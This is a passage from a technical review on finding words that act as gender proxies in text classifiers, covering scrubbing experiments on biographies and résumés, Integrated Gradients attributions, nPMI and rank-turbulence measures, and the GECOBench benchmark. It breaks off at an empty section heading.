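Deleting the college's name sets *λ*ₚ to zero, but the college still influences the score by *λ*ₓ*β*, through the clubs, prizes and societies associated with it. To cancel that influence, *λ*ₚ has to equal −*λ*ₓ*β*, which is possible only if the college remains among the inputs. Kilbertus and colleagues found that removing the proxy is enough when it has no effect on the other inputs, which is unlikely for a college.

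Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, applied these ideas to embeddings. They took proxies from an existing list of gendered word pairs. For resolving variables, they chose adjectives and nouns whose embeddings correlated with gender. This makes the method easy to automate, but a correlation with gender cannot show that gender's influence on these words is acceptable.

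### Which words carry gender

The most obvious gender markers are pronouns, titles, first names and nouns like "waitress" whose meaning includes gender. Scrubbing usually removes the first three but can miss the nouns.

"Husband" and "mother" usually point to women, but "married" can point to either gender, depending on the kind of text. *Bias Aware AI*, a student report by Saran and George from the University at Buffalo, found that "married" was one of the strongest signs of a woman in the biographies and obituaries it studied. On résumés for technology jobs, the word points to men, according to an interview that Prasanna Parasurama, a researcher on hiring algorithms, gave to Emory Goizueta Business School. References to parenthood were also among the most predictive terms for men. Parasurama's explanation is that employers tend to see fathers as more responsible and mothers as less reliable,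 so men have more reason to mention their children. A list of proxy words based on intuition, or on a different kind of text, could therefore link a word to the wrong gender.

Hobbies and institutions can also stand in for gender. Parasurama mentions dancing and ballet for women and wrestling for men. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions for a proxy on such details in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, which differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. For example, "building custom PCs" suggested a man and "baking pastries" a woman. All the language models they tested for recognition could infer gender from these details, with F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) between 0.911 and 0.980. Removing hobbies and activities made gender harder to infer. The details also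 influenced hiring decisions across 18 models, which tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although gender made less difference than ethnicity. Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical details, so real résumés probably reveal less.

Health terms can indicate gender almost as directly as pronouns. In the obituaries that Saran and George studied, "breast cancer" indicated a woman and "heart attack" a man. They also used SHAP to find the 20 tokens that most influenced a BERT gender classifier in each of 200 obituaries. Health terms made up 19% of these tokens for women and 8% for men, family terms 34% and 18%, and academic and military terms 7% and 22%.

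Stylistic cues to gender are the hardest to list. Parasurama reports that women use more words about emotions or attitudes, such as "warmly" and "closely". Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a medical training programme and found "emotional" and "humanitarian" more typical of letters about women. After they neutralised explicit gender markers, their classifiers guessed gender with up to 68% accuracy. Always guessing "male" would have done slightly better, because 69% of the letters were about men. Their word lists therefore need some caution, as they come partly from explaining those classifiers.

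Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, provide cleaner evidence about style. They had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, combining each profile with 20 men's and 20 women's names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered nouns. A simple word-based classifier could still tell which résumés had carried a man's name, with 82.5% accuracy for ChatGPT's résumés and 87.7% for Gemini's, compared with 50% for guessing. The main clue was the word for "specialist". Résumés written for women more often used the neutral "Fachkraft", while those written for men more often used "Fachmann" or, in Gemini's case, "Profi". The researchers had merged "Fachmann" and the feminine "Fachfrau" into a single form. Since the qualifications were identical, the difference came entirely from the wording. Leininger and colleagues stress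 that this association is not evidence of discriminatory hiring, and they did not test whether the wording influences decisions.

### Occupational words on real résumés

Occupational words are the most troublesome group, because a hiring classifier can hardly do without them. In *Invisible Signals*, a master's thesis at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Buyreu Real (2025) measured how much these words reveal about gender compared with other kinds of words. The thesis used 817 résumés donated by people living in Europe, 396 men and 421 women. The donors stated their own gender, so it did not have to be inferred from pronouns, as is usually done.

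A language model sorted the vocabulary into groups, and Buyreu Real checked the results by hand. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, then learned to predict gender from one group alone or from everything except that group.

| Word group | Accuracy with only this group | Accuracy without this group |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Proper nouns | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Skills | 0.60 | 0.71 |
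| Locations | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Connecting words | 0.52 | 0.68 |

With all the groups included, accuracy was 0.70. Occupational words alone were at least as accurate as the whole résumé, and removing them lowered accuracy by far the most. Words more typical of women's résumés included "assistant", "administrative" and "cashier", while "manager", "business" and "engineering" were more typical of men's. "Waitress" ranked seventh among the words associated with women.

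The gap between occupations and the other groups is large, but the smaller differences in the table mean little. Each figure is the best of at least ten runs, so all of them are probably too high. A control using texts that were supposed to have no words left still distinguished some men from women, which should be impossible with blank texts.

A proxy affects anyone who uses the word, including people of the other gender. Buyreu Real points out that such a model may treat a woman who is an engineer as a man. This might protect her from a biased classifier, while a man with a background in administration could be disadvantaged.

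### Removing gender in three steps

Saran and George tried to remove gender from biographical texts and measured what remained. They used two collections of Wikipedia biographies and 26,661 obituaries from *The New York Times*, and labelled each person male or female by counting pronouns.

They proceeded in three cumulative steps:

1. Replace titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" with "Mx".
2. Replace gendered pronouns with "they", "them" and "their".
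3. Replace the person's name with "This person" and gendered nouns with neutral ones, so that "actor" and "actress" both become "performer".

Three models then predicted gender: a bag-of-words classifier, a fine-tuned BERT, and LLaMA-2, a language model given instructions but not trained for the task.

| Texts | Always guessing "male" | Model | After step 1 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBios (728,321 texts) | 83% | Bag of words | 91.1% | 86.5% |
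| | | BERT | 92.3% | 88.2% |
| | | LLaMA-2 | 95.2% | 82.8% |
| Wikipedia biographies (99,994 texts) | 70% | Bag of words | 94.7% | 92.7% |
| | | BERT | 93.2% | 87.7% |
| Obituaries (26,661 texts) | 82% | Bag of words | 93.5% | 89.2% |
| | | BERT | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| | | LLaMA-2 | 97.9% | 86.5% |

Saran and George's conclusion that gender stayed predictable well above chance in every case holds for most rows, but not for LLaMA-2 on WikiBios, where its score of 82.8% is no better than always guessing "male". The bag-of-words model beat that guess by only 3.5 points on the same texts. The longer texts give the clearest evidence that gender stayed predictable. BERT's score barely fell on the obituaries, and the bag-of-words model stayed 22.7 points above the guess on the second Wikipedia collection.

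It is also unclear which words had been removed for the "after step 1" figures. The report first says that step 1 removes only titles, but later describes the step 1 texts as having no pronouns either. The second description seems more likely, because the labels come from counting pronouns, and a bag-of-words model trained on texts with pronouns should have scored close to 100%. If the pronouns had already been removed, the drop between the two columns mainly reflects the loss of names and gendered nouns.

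After the third step, "performer" became a sign of a woman, as "actress" had been. Saran and George describe this as the model learning that the neutral word stands for the original. A simpler explanation is that merging "actor" and "actress" hides gender only if the combined word is equally common in men's and women's biographies. If a larger share of the women than of the men in the biographies are actors, "performer" will still point to women. The same problem arises with "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" in the German résumés.

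### Words that signal gender only in a phrase

Two of the strongest signs of a man in the obituaries were "air" and "world", which have no obvious connection with men. Saran and George suspected that the words came from phrases such as "air force" and "world war". To check, they extracted the ten words on either side of each occurrence and counted the phrases.

Military phrases with "air" occurred 1,174 times in men's obituaries and 21 times in women's, a ratio of 56 to 1. But 82% of the obituaries are about men, so a phrase that was equally common for both would already have a ratio of 4.6 to 1. That is higher than the 4 to 1 that Saran and George had set as the threshold for confirming their suspicion about "air". Dividing the counts by the number of obituaries for each gender gives a fairer comparison:

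| Phrases | Count, men | Count, women | Per 100 men's obituaries | Per 100 women's obituaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "air force", "air corps", "air command", "air base", "air raid" | 1,174 | 21 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| "fresh air", "on the air", "open air", "air pollution" | 156 | 95 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| "world war" | 631 | 14 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| "world series", "world championship", "world record" | 221 | 59 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
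| "world music", "throughout the world", "around the world" | 111 | 80 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The count for "world war" leaves out separate entries for "world war i" and "world war ii", which it probably already includes.

The report's main finding holds, but two of its other conclusions do not. Military uses of "air" are about 12 times as common in men's obituaries as in women's, and "world war" is about ten times as common. Without the military phrases, "air" would be slightly more common in women's obituaries. However, phrases like "fresh air", which the report calls roughly balanced, are nearly three times as common in women's obituaries. The sports phrases together are also slightly more common for women, though the report treats them as a male signal.

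Saran and George call words like "air" second-order proxies because "air" is linked to "air force", which is linked to men. They recommend removing "air force" but keeping "air" on its own, since deleting "air" everywhere would also damage sentences about fresh air. Even so, removing the phrase "world war" from an obituary deletes a fact about the person's life.

### How pretraining adds to the problem

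A bag-of-words model can only learn associations that occur in its own training texts. A classifier built on BERT starts with many associations between ordinary words and gender, because BERT learned to predict masked words during its general training. When the masked word is "his" or "her", predictions improve if the model has learned which jobs, hobbies and illnesses tend to go with each.

Similar embeddings make proxies harder to remove one at a time. If a classifier learns to mark down "ballet", it may also mark down a word with a similar embedding that hardly occurs in its training data. A pretrained model can also use combinations of words. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) found that on résumés without names, gendered words or hobbies, a pretrained model predicted gender better than one based on word counts (0.82 against 0.75,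 where 0.5 is guessing).

Saran and George sorted 1,200 of LLaMA-2's explanations for its guesses about gender into categories. Of these, 28% relied on stereotypes about occupations, 21% on leftover parts of names, and 19% on clues from time and place. Another 12% treated the neutral "they" as referring to a man. One explanation was that someone who had played in Russia's second division, a description with no gendered terms, was probably a man because women's football is less common there. A model's explanations may differ from what produced its answers, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how LLaMA-2 inferred gender.

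### Words that are both gendered and relevant

The hardest words to decide on are those that reveal gender and also matter for the task. "Hysterectomy" in a medical record almost always identifies a patient who was female at birth, but it is also a fact about her health. A classifier that predicts complications might make more mistakes about women if the word were removed. The same word has no proper use in screening job applications. Whether a word is a proxy or a resolving variable therefore depends on the task.

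The name of a women's college is a harder case because it reveals the applicant's gender but also shows an employer where she studied. Amazon's tool marked down graduates of two such colleges, which is a good reason to remove the names. But removing them also hides a qualification that may have helped those applicants, while the names of mixed colleges stay in.

Buyreu Real argues in the thesis that applicants can avoid words like "waitress" but cannot leave out their occupations and skills without making their résumés less useful. Buyreu Real therefore places the responsibility on employers and developers, and suggests hiding some groups of words during the first automated screening and restoring them when a person reads the résumé. This might work for locations, which reveal little about gender anyway, but it would be much harder for occupations.

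Parasurama doubts that anyone can blind an algorithm to gender. In the interview with Emory Goizueta Business School, he recommends openly taking gender into account and monitoring outcomes for differences between groups. This keeps the relevant words, but it requires data on applicants' gender and a choice between fairness measures that can conflict. Equal outcomes for men and women overall would also not help a woman whose score fell because she had captained a women's chess club.

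The case for removing a word is much stronger when it helps predict the label only because of past discrimination. "Women's", which Amazon's tool marked down, has no bearing on how well someone writes software. "Nursing" predicts that someone is a nurse because it describes the job, and it would still do so if employers had always treated men and women alike. Since the two kinds of word can look the same in the data, a developer has to find out how the labels came about before deciding which words to delete.

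## Turning token attributions into a list of candidate proxy words

An IG score describes one word in one prediction by one model, but a removal list applies to every text the classifier handles. Building the list from these scores involves choosing a model to explain, combining scores from thousands of texts, and deciding how high a word's combined score must be for it to be listed.

### Which model to explain

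IG can test both conditions for a proxy word, but each test needs a different model. Running IG on a classifier that predicts gender from the same texts shows which words help predict gender, and running it on the task classifier shows which words influence its decisions.

Suppose a developer checks a classifier that picks out nurses, and averages each of four words' IG scores over many biographies. The scores below are invented, and the cut-off is 0.05 for both models.

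| Word | Score towards "woman" | Score towards "nurse" | Gender score only | Task score only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.25 | 0.10 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| sorority | 0.12 | 0.01 | flagged | – | – |
| nursing | 0.08 | 0.50 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| registered | 0.01 | 0.25 | – | flagged | – |

Using only the gender classifier, the developer would delete "sorority", which hardly affects this task classifier (though it might affect a later version trained without "she"). The task classifier alone would lead the developer to delete "registered", which indicates a nurse's qualifications but not gender. Requiring high scores from both classifiers leaves "she" and "nursing". Since "nursing" describes the job, someone still has to judge whether each candidate is a legitimate basis for the decision before removing it.

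Using the same attribution cut-off for both models is a simplification. Because of completeness, the word attributions sum to at most 0.5 for a gender classifier that gives a blank text a 50% chance of being about a woman, but they can sum to almost 1 for a nurse classifier that starts near zero. Comparing ranks is safer, for example by taking the top 10% of words from each model.

The sign of each score also matters. If the classifier fails to label women who are surgeons as surgeons, the candidate proxy words are those with a positive score towards "woman" and a negative score towards "surgeon".

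The gender classifier's training texts also matter. If they contain pronouns, the classifier will rely on them, and other words may get almost no attribution. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, removed 20 obvious gender words from about 1,300 hospital documents. After one pass through the training data, a BERT gender classifier scored −0.06 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 on the original text. After ten passes it scored 0.88. So the remaining words carried plenty of information about gender, but the classifier needed longer to learn it, and attributions computed after one pass would have been useless for finding proxy words.

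Results for more recent embeddings are similar. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic CVs, half of them men's. Gender classifiers were right 97% to 99.5% of the time with the original biographies and 74.5% to 80.2% with scrubbed ones. A candidate list limited to names and pronouns would miss whatever the classifiers were using in the scrubbed biographies.

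*Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations* turns the comparison of two models into a measure. It trains one BERT model on the task and another to predict gender, then takes the top *k*% of tokens for each model in each text. If *T*<sub>task</sub> and *T*<sub>gender</sub> are the two sets, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{|T_{\text{task}} \cap T_{\text{gender}}|}{|T_{\text{task}} \cup T_{\text{gender}}|}$$

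which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. Repeating this for many values of *k* gives a curve, and the area under it summarises how similar the two rankings are. The paper ranks tokens by attention, the weights with which a model draws on each token while processing the others. Researchers disagree about whether attention explains predictions, but the same calculation works with IG scores.

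For a sentiment classifier trained on 33,600 Amazon book reviews, the area was 0.775. In one negative review by a woman, the classifier put weight on "story", "style" and "dementia", topics that the gender model associated with women. The paper treats an area near 0.5 as a sign of little indirect bias. This standard is generous because unrelated rankings would give an area of 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.39.

 

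Some of the overlap may also be unrelated to gender, because both models start from the same BERT and may rely on the same tokens whatever they are trained to predict. Comparing the task classifier with a third model, trained on a label unrelated to gender or the task, would show how much overlap to expect regardless of gender.

### From single texts to a vocabulary

The simplest way to combine scores is to average each word's signed score over all the texts that contain it, but opposite effects cancel. If "married" gets +0.2 in half of the biographies and −0.2 in the other half, its average is zero, although it matters in all of them. Averaging absolute scores gives 0.2 and keeps the word on the list, but small random scores then add up instead of canceling. Calculating both averages takes little extra computation, and a large gap between their magnitudes shows that a word's effect depends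 on context.

Summing a word's scores instead of averaging them gives more weight to common words. If "she" averages 0.25 in 5,000 biographies and "sorority" averages 0.12 in 20, their totals are 1,250 and 2.4. Totals are useful for finding the words behind an overall gap between men and women, but averages are better for finding words that strongly affect a few people, such as the name of a women's college.

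Another option is to keep only the top few words in each text. Jeyaraj and Delany (2024), in *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text*, kept three, using a BERT model that detects gender stereotypes. For "She liked to bake cookies and pies all day", the three were "she", "liked" and "bake". They ranked words by attention score divided by SHAP value. This is an odd way to combine two measures of importance, because the formula as printed gives a word a higher score the closer its positive SHAP value is to zero.

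Averages have a serious weakness with rare words, as Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022) found in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*. They used IG to find the words that characterise eight genres of web text, such as news stories and how-to guides, in a collection of 38,760 texts. Their method has these steps:

1. Train a classifier on a random 67% of the texts and calculate IG scores for the rest.
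2. Divide the scores in each text by their L2 norm, so that every text counts about equally.
3. Keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each correctly classified text, and average each word's scores by genre.
4. Repeat the whole process 100 times with new random splits and a newly initialised final layer.
5. Keep words that made the selection in at least 70% of the runs, and drop very rare ones (the minimum was about five texts).

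Without the last step, the top ten words for informational texts included "lollies", "verdant", "gerald" and "exaggerating". Nine of the ten appeared in only one of the 100 runs, and the other appeared in three. The first stable word, "abstract", ranked 45th and appeared in 98 runs. To collect 100 stable words for a genre, the researchers had to go down to rank 22,940 on average.

Rare words probably rank so high because the average covers only texts in which the word made the top 20. A word that scored very high in one text and missed the top 20 in all the others keeps that one score as its average, while a common word needs high scores in many texts.

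Retraining can change the explanation even when the prediction stays the same. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) describes a film review that two models, differing only in their random starting values, both classified as positive. The top quarter of tokens included "substance" and "coloring" for one model and "heart" and "suspense" for the other. The two sets contained ten distinct tokens, only two of which appeared in both. For another review, the two sets were identical, so a single text is weak evidence of how stable a method is.

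A hundred runs may be too many for a developer with a large dataset. At the speed Aghababaei and colleagues reached, calculating IG scores for a third of the Bias in Bios biographies would take about 17 hours, so a hundred runs would take ten weeks. Five or ten runs on a sample of biographies would be enough to find words like "lollies".

Stability does not guarantee that a word is meaningful. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, listed "1867" as a stable sign of narrative texts, with a selection frequency of 92%. All the runs draw on the same collection, so its quirks recur in each one. This matters less for a list of proxies, because the developer wants to find quirks of the training data that consistently shift predictions.

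The method's restriction to correctly classified texts also needs changing. It makes sense for describing a genre, but here it would discard the biographies of women surgeons whom the classifier failed to recognise. Rönnqvist and colleagues note that the method could target wrong predictions instead. A developer could rank the words that most lowered the score for "surgeon" in those biographies, and compare them with the same ranking for male surgeons the classifier missed.

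Rankings by occupation help with words like "nursing". A gender classifier trained on all occupations associates "nursing" with women because most nurses are women. Training on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation largely removes that reason, so the highest scores should go to words that distinguish women from men within the same job. Such words would still exist, since De-Arteaga and colleagues could predict gender even from a balanced sample.

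People then need to review the list, and they may not agree. Aghababaei and colleagues asked three psychologists to check the words IG had highlighted as expressing agency. The psychologists found false alarms in about 20% of the 178 texts. Two of them agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 for false alarms and 0.66 for hits (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but the third agreed with them much less, at 0.21 to 0.30. Reviewers of a removal list have a harder task, because they must decide whether a word is relevant to the job as well as whether it is gendered. It seems wise to have several reviewers and decide beforehand how to handle disagreements.

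### Comparing a candidate with a gender-swapped copy

Kumar, Grosz and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Words in Job Advertisements Responsible for Gender Bias*, looked for gendered words without training a gender classifier. Their model takes a job advertisement and a candidate's biography and scores their relevance to each other from 0 to 1, which determines the candidate's rank. They used 2,085 British advertisements for 14 jobs and 1,400 biographies from Bias in Bios, with 50 men and 50 women for each job. They renamed all the men "bob" and the women "alice".

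For each biography *c*, they made a copy *c′* with the name, pronouns and titles swapped. The algorithm then scores the words of the advertisement, not those of the biography:

1. Calculate the IG score of each advertisement word twice, once with the original biography and once with the copy. The baseline is a masked text of the same length.
2. Take the absolute difference between the two scores, *t*ᵢ = |IGᵢ(*c*) − IGᵢ(*c′*)|. If "software" gets 0.30 when the candidate is "he" and 0.22 when the candidate is "she", the difference is 0.08.
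3. Apply the softmax function, which turns the differences into positive shares that add up to 1: *p*ᵢ = exp(*t*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*t*ⱼ).
4. Set any share below 1/*n* to zero, where *n* is the number of tokens in the advertisement. An equal division would give each token 1/*n*.
5. Multiply the shares by 1/log(rank + 1), so that candidates near the top count more. With logarithms to base 2, the first candidate has a weight of 1 and the seventh a weight of one third.
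6. Add up the results over all candidates and flag the words whose total exceeds a threshold *θ*.

Because both texts are compared with the same blank baseline, unchanged words can get different scores, which they couldn't if the swapped text were the baseline. A large difference for "software" means the word's contribution depends on the candidate's apparent gender. It doesn't mean the model treats "software" as a male word, and because step 2 drops the sign, it doesn't show which gender benefits.

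The softmax step gives words with large and small differences similar shares. Suppose one word in a 300-token advertisement has a difference of 0.2, another has 0.01 and the rest have zero. Both words pass the cut-off, but the first word's share is only 21% larger than the second's, although its difference is 20 times as large. The final ranking may therefore depend more on how often a word passes the cut-off than on how much the swap changes its score. The printed algorithm also seems to leave out a step that rescales the totals. Kumar and colleagues compare their lowest threshold, 0.002, with the 1/512 chance of picking a given token at random, which makes sense only if the totals have been rescaled.

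The system ranked candidates reasonably well but treated men and women very differently. The average absolute gap between the shares of suitable women and suitable men it recommended was 32.6 percentage points. Most of the words the algorithm flagged were about the job itself. The table gives results for *θ* = 0.05, the strictest threshold, and compares them with a list of gendered wording compiled by social psychologists.

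| Job | Most frequent flagged words | Flagged words per advertisement | Psychologists' words per advertisement | Words on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | software, engineer, team, development | 6.0 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Nurse | nurse, nursing, nurses, residents | 6.7 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Teacher | school, pupils, teaching, teachers | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| Dentist | dental, dentist, practice, associate | 5.3 | 3.7 | 0.2 |

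The psychologists' list contains words such as "lead", "support" and "ambitious". The advertisements are about 250 to 400 words long, so two random selections of this size would share roughly 0.1 words on average. The actual overlap is barely higher. This isn't very surprising, because the psychologists were interested in how wording affects human readers, while the algorithm selects words whose effect on a ranking model changes with the candidate's gender.

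Job words may also dominate because the algorithm uses absolute differences, which favor words with large IG scores. The model learned to match advertisements with biographies, so "nurse" probably has a large score for every candidate, and a 10% change in a large score can exceed a 50% change in a small one. Dividing each difference by the word's usual score would help separate importance from sensitivity to gender. Swapping "bob" for another man's name would also help, by showing how much the scores change when gender stays the same.

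Deleting the flagged words would be a poor remedy. A nursing advertisement without "nurse", "nursing" or "residents" would give the model little to match, and the candidate's biography would still say "she". The flagged words are better read as showing where the effect of gender appears in the model's calculation. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether removing the words reduces the disparity, and left debiasing to future work. They also had to remove punctuation, numbers and common function words from the lists, and could not explain why these appeared.

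### Choosing words without attributions

Counting words is a much cheaper way to find those associated with gender. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, select words by normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI). For a word *w* and a gender *g*,

$$\mathrm{nPMI}(w; g) = \frac{1}{-\log p(w, g)}\,\log\frac{p(w, g)}{p(w)\,p(g)}$$

where *p*(*w*, *g*) is the share of texts that contain the word and belong to that gender. The second factor is ordinary pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares this share with what it would be if word and gender were unrelated. Dividing by −log *p*(*w*, *g*) puts the result between −1 (never together) and 1 (always together), with 0 for no association.

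The next table applies the formula to an invented set of 500 women's and 500 men's résumés, using natural logarithms.

| Word | Women's résumés | Men's résumés | PMI with women | nPMI with women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word used by one woman | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| ballet | 20 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| family | 200 | 100 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Plain PMI can score a word that one woman happened to use as highly as "ballet". Normalising the score (nPMI) helps, but Panda and colleagues warn that rare combinations tend to dominate such scores, so the threshold needs to be chosen carefully. They flag a word if its nPMI with either group of pronouns reaches a threshold, which they chose by accuracy on held-out data. In Bias in Bios, "husband" and "yoga" were associated with "she", and "software" and "technology" with "he". Masking the flagged words during training narrowed the TPR gap.

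The difference between a word's PMI with women and its PMI with men is the logarithm of how many times more common the word is among women than among men. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) shows that an odds ratio can approximate a PMI-based measure of this kind. Odds ratios have standard confidence intervals, so a developer can leave out words whose association with gender might be due to chance.

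Embeddings offer a different measure. Minot and colleagues averaged the embeddings of hand-picked female words, did the same for male words, and calculated how close every other word was to each average:

$$b(w) = \cos(v_w, v_{\text{female}}) - \cos(v_w, v_{\text{male}})$$

Here *v* is an embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Comparing embeddings works for words that are rare in the dataset, but it mainly reflects associations from the model's earlier training. A word can be strongly gendered in hospital notes but look neutral in BERT's embeddings. The choice of model also matters. With no training on gender, a simple classifier that looked up the most similar documents scored 0.69 with BERT's embeddings and 0.44 with those of a version of BERT trained on clinical notes, on the same scale as before.

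To find words that are gendered in the notes themselves, Minot and colleagues used rank-turbulence divergence, which *Allotaxonometry and rank-turbulence divergence* (2020) introduced for comparing ranked lists of anything from baby names to tree species. It ranks all words by frequency, separately for women and men, and gives each word a contribution of

$$\delta_w = \frac{\alpha + 1}{\alpha}\left|\frac{1}{r_{w,\text{female}}^{\,\alpha}} - \frac{1}{r_{w,\text{male}}^{\,\alpha}}\right|^{1/(\alpha + 1)}$$

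where *r* is the word's rank and *α* controls how much rare words count. Minot and colleagues set *α* to 1/3 after inspecting plots of their data. With that setting, a word ranked 10th for women and 1,000th for men contributes 1.87, while a word ranked 1,000th and 100,000th contributes 0.59. The ratio between the ranks is the same, but the more common word counts about three times as much. The measure therefore leans towards common words, whereas PMI leans towards rare ones.

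In notes on 46,520 intensive-care patients, pronouns contributed most to the divergence, followed by words such as "husband", "daughter" and "hysterectomy". The top 268 words accounted for 10% of the total. Minot and colleagues removed words from the top of this list until they reached a chosen percentage of the total. *A suite of allotaxonometric tools for the comparison of complex systems* (St-Onge, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) provides software for the calculation in Matlab, JavaScript and Python.

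None of the three measures uses the task classifier, so they would flag "sorority" in the nurse example whether or not it affected anyone's result. A developer could use nPMI to measure a word's link with gender and IG to measure its influence on the task classifier. This avoids training a gender classifier, whose explanations may change with each random initialization.

A gender classifier is still useful for words whose link to gender depends on context. IG can give "air" a high score in "air force" and a low one in "fresh air", while a count of single words doesn't distinguish the two uses. But averaging the scores of "air" over all texts combines both uses, so the developer would have to rank phrases as well as words.

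## How accurately attributions pick out gendered words and biased predictions

A removal list built from IG scores is useful only if the scores identify the words the classifier relied on. This is hard to check on real biographies, because nobody knows for certain which words those are. Some researchers have therefore written texts in which only certain words can reveal the label. Others have compared the scores with a separate measurement, such as the effect of swapping "she" for "he".

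### Sentences that differ only in gender

In *GECOBench* (2024), Wilming, Schulze and colleagues wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books. A classifier then had to predict which version it was given. The journal version came out in January 2026.

The first dataset changes every gendered word, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The second changes only the words that refer to the subject, so the male version is "He touches the heart of his Aunt". All the other words are the same in the male and female versions, so "heart" gives no information about the label, and a correct attribution should go to the altered words. The non-binary version also changes the verb ("they touch"), which is another clue to the label. This may not have affected the results, because the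 data files that Wilming and colleagues describe contain only male and female sentences.

They scored each method by mass accuracy, which is the share of a sentence's attribution that falls on the altered words:

$$\mathrm{MA} = \sum_j s_j h_j$$

Here *s*ⱼ is the score of word *j*, rescaled so that the scores in the sentence are positive and add to 1, and *h*ⱼ is 1 for altered words and 0 for the rest. If a sentence has two altered words and one of them gets 0.9 while an unrelated word gets 0.1, the mass accuracy is 0.9. The measure doesn't penalise a method for ignoring the second altered word, since a model may need only one pronoun to get the answer.

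To see how pretraining affects attributions, the researchers trained different parts of BERT and left the rest unchanged. They also trained a small model with a single attention layer from scratch. They gave every model except the untrained BERT a new classification layer.

| Model | Embeddings | Attention layers | Accuracy, all gendered words changed | Accuracy, only subject's words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
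| Untrained BERT | fixed | fixed | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| Classification layer only | fixed | fixed | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| New embeddings | from scratch | fixed | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Fine-tuned embeddings | fine-tuned | fixed | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Small model, no pretraining | from scratch | from scratch | 99.5% | 85.1% |

IG did better than the other attribution methods for every version of BERT on both datasets. LIME and Gradient SHAP also did well. But the scores were low in absolute terms. Most methods put less than 25% of their attribution on the altered words when only the subject's words changed, though many passed 25% when all gendered words changed.

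Whether 25% is a good result depends on what fraction of the sentence's words were altered, since random scores would on average give those words the same fraction of the attribution. If two of twenty words are altered, chance is 10%, so 25% is much better than chance, but three quarters of the attribution still falls on words that carry no information about the label.

No attribution method did as well as a simple statistic computed without the model, the covariance between a word's weighted frequency in a sentence and the label. This isn't surprising, because counting works best when individual words are informative on their own, as the altered words are. The result supports the earlier suggestion of using nPMI to measure a word's link with gender.

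### How pretraining changed the attributions

When all gendered words changed, more attribution fell on the altered words in the two BERT models with only their embeddings and classification layer trained than in the other versions of BERT. Accuracy can't explain this, since all four trained versions were at least 98.7% accurate. Attributions were generally better still for the small model trained only on this dataset. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender associations from pretraining, which draw attribution towards words such as "kitchen" even when the training data doesn't link them to gender.

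This seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Full fine-tuning also updates the embeddings, but it did worse than training the embeddings with the attention layers fixed. One reason may be the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. It was 0.01 for the model with fine-tuned embeddings and 0.000005 for full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning probably moved the embeddings very little. Another possible reason, unrelated to bias, is that when only the embeddings can change, training may push those of "she" and "he" further from the baseline, which could raise their attributions because IG multiplies the gradient by that distance. The small model also differs from BERT in size and depth, not only in pretraining.

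Developers usually fine-tune all of BERT, so the less favourable result is more relevant to them. In one example sentence, gradient times input gave a high score to "she" in the model with new embeddings, but to the name "Bella" in the fully fine-tuned model.

A low mass accuracy can also mean that the attribution is right and the model is biased. If BERT uses "kitchen" to predict that a sentence is about a woman, IG should assign attribution to "kitchen", but this lowers its score on the benchmark. The researchers state that they define correctness by association with the label, not by what the model uses.

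A word can receive attribution without being associated with the gender label, even in a model without bias. Suppose the male and female versions of a sentence differ only in the words for the subject, as in "He visits the aunt and her friends" and "She visits the aunt and her friends". "Aunt" appears equally often in both versions, so it isn't associated with the label, but a model can use it to work out that "her" refers to the aunt and should be ignored. Statisticians call such a word a suppressor variable, and Wilming and colleagues cite earlier work in which attribution methods consistently assigned importance to suppressors. A removal list based only on a gender classifier's attributions could therefore include words that aren't associated with the gender label.

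The benchmark also covers only explicit gender words. Each sentence appears in every version, so the data contains no proxies like "nursing", and a high score would not show that IG can find them.

### Attributions and the effect of swapping identity words

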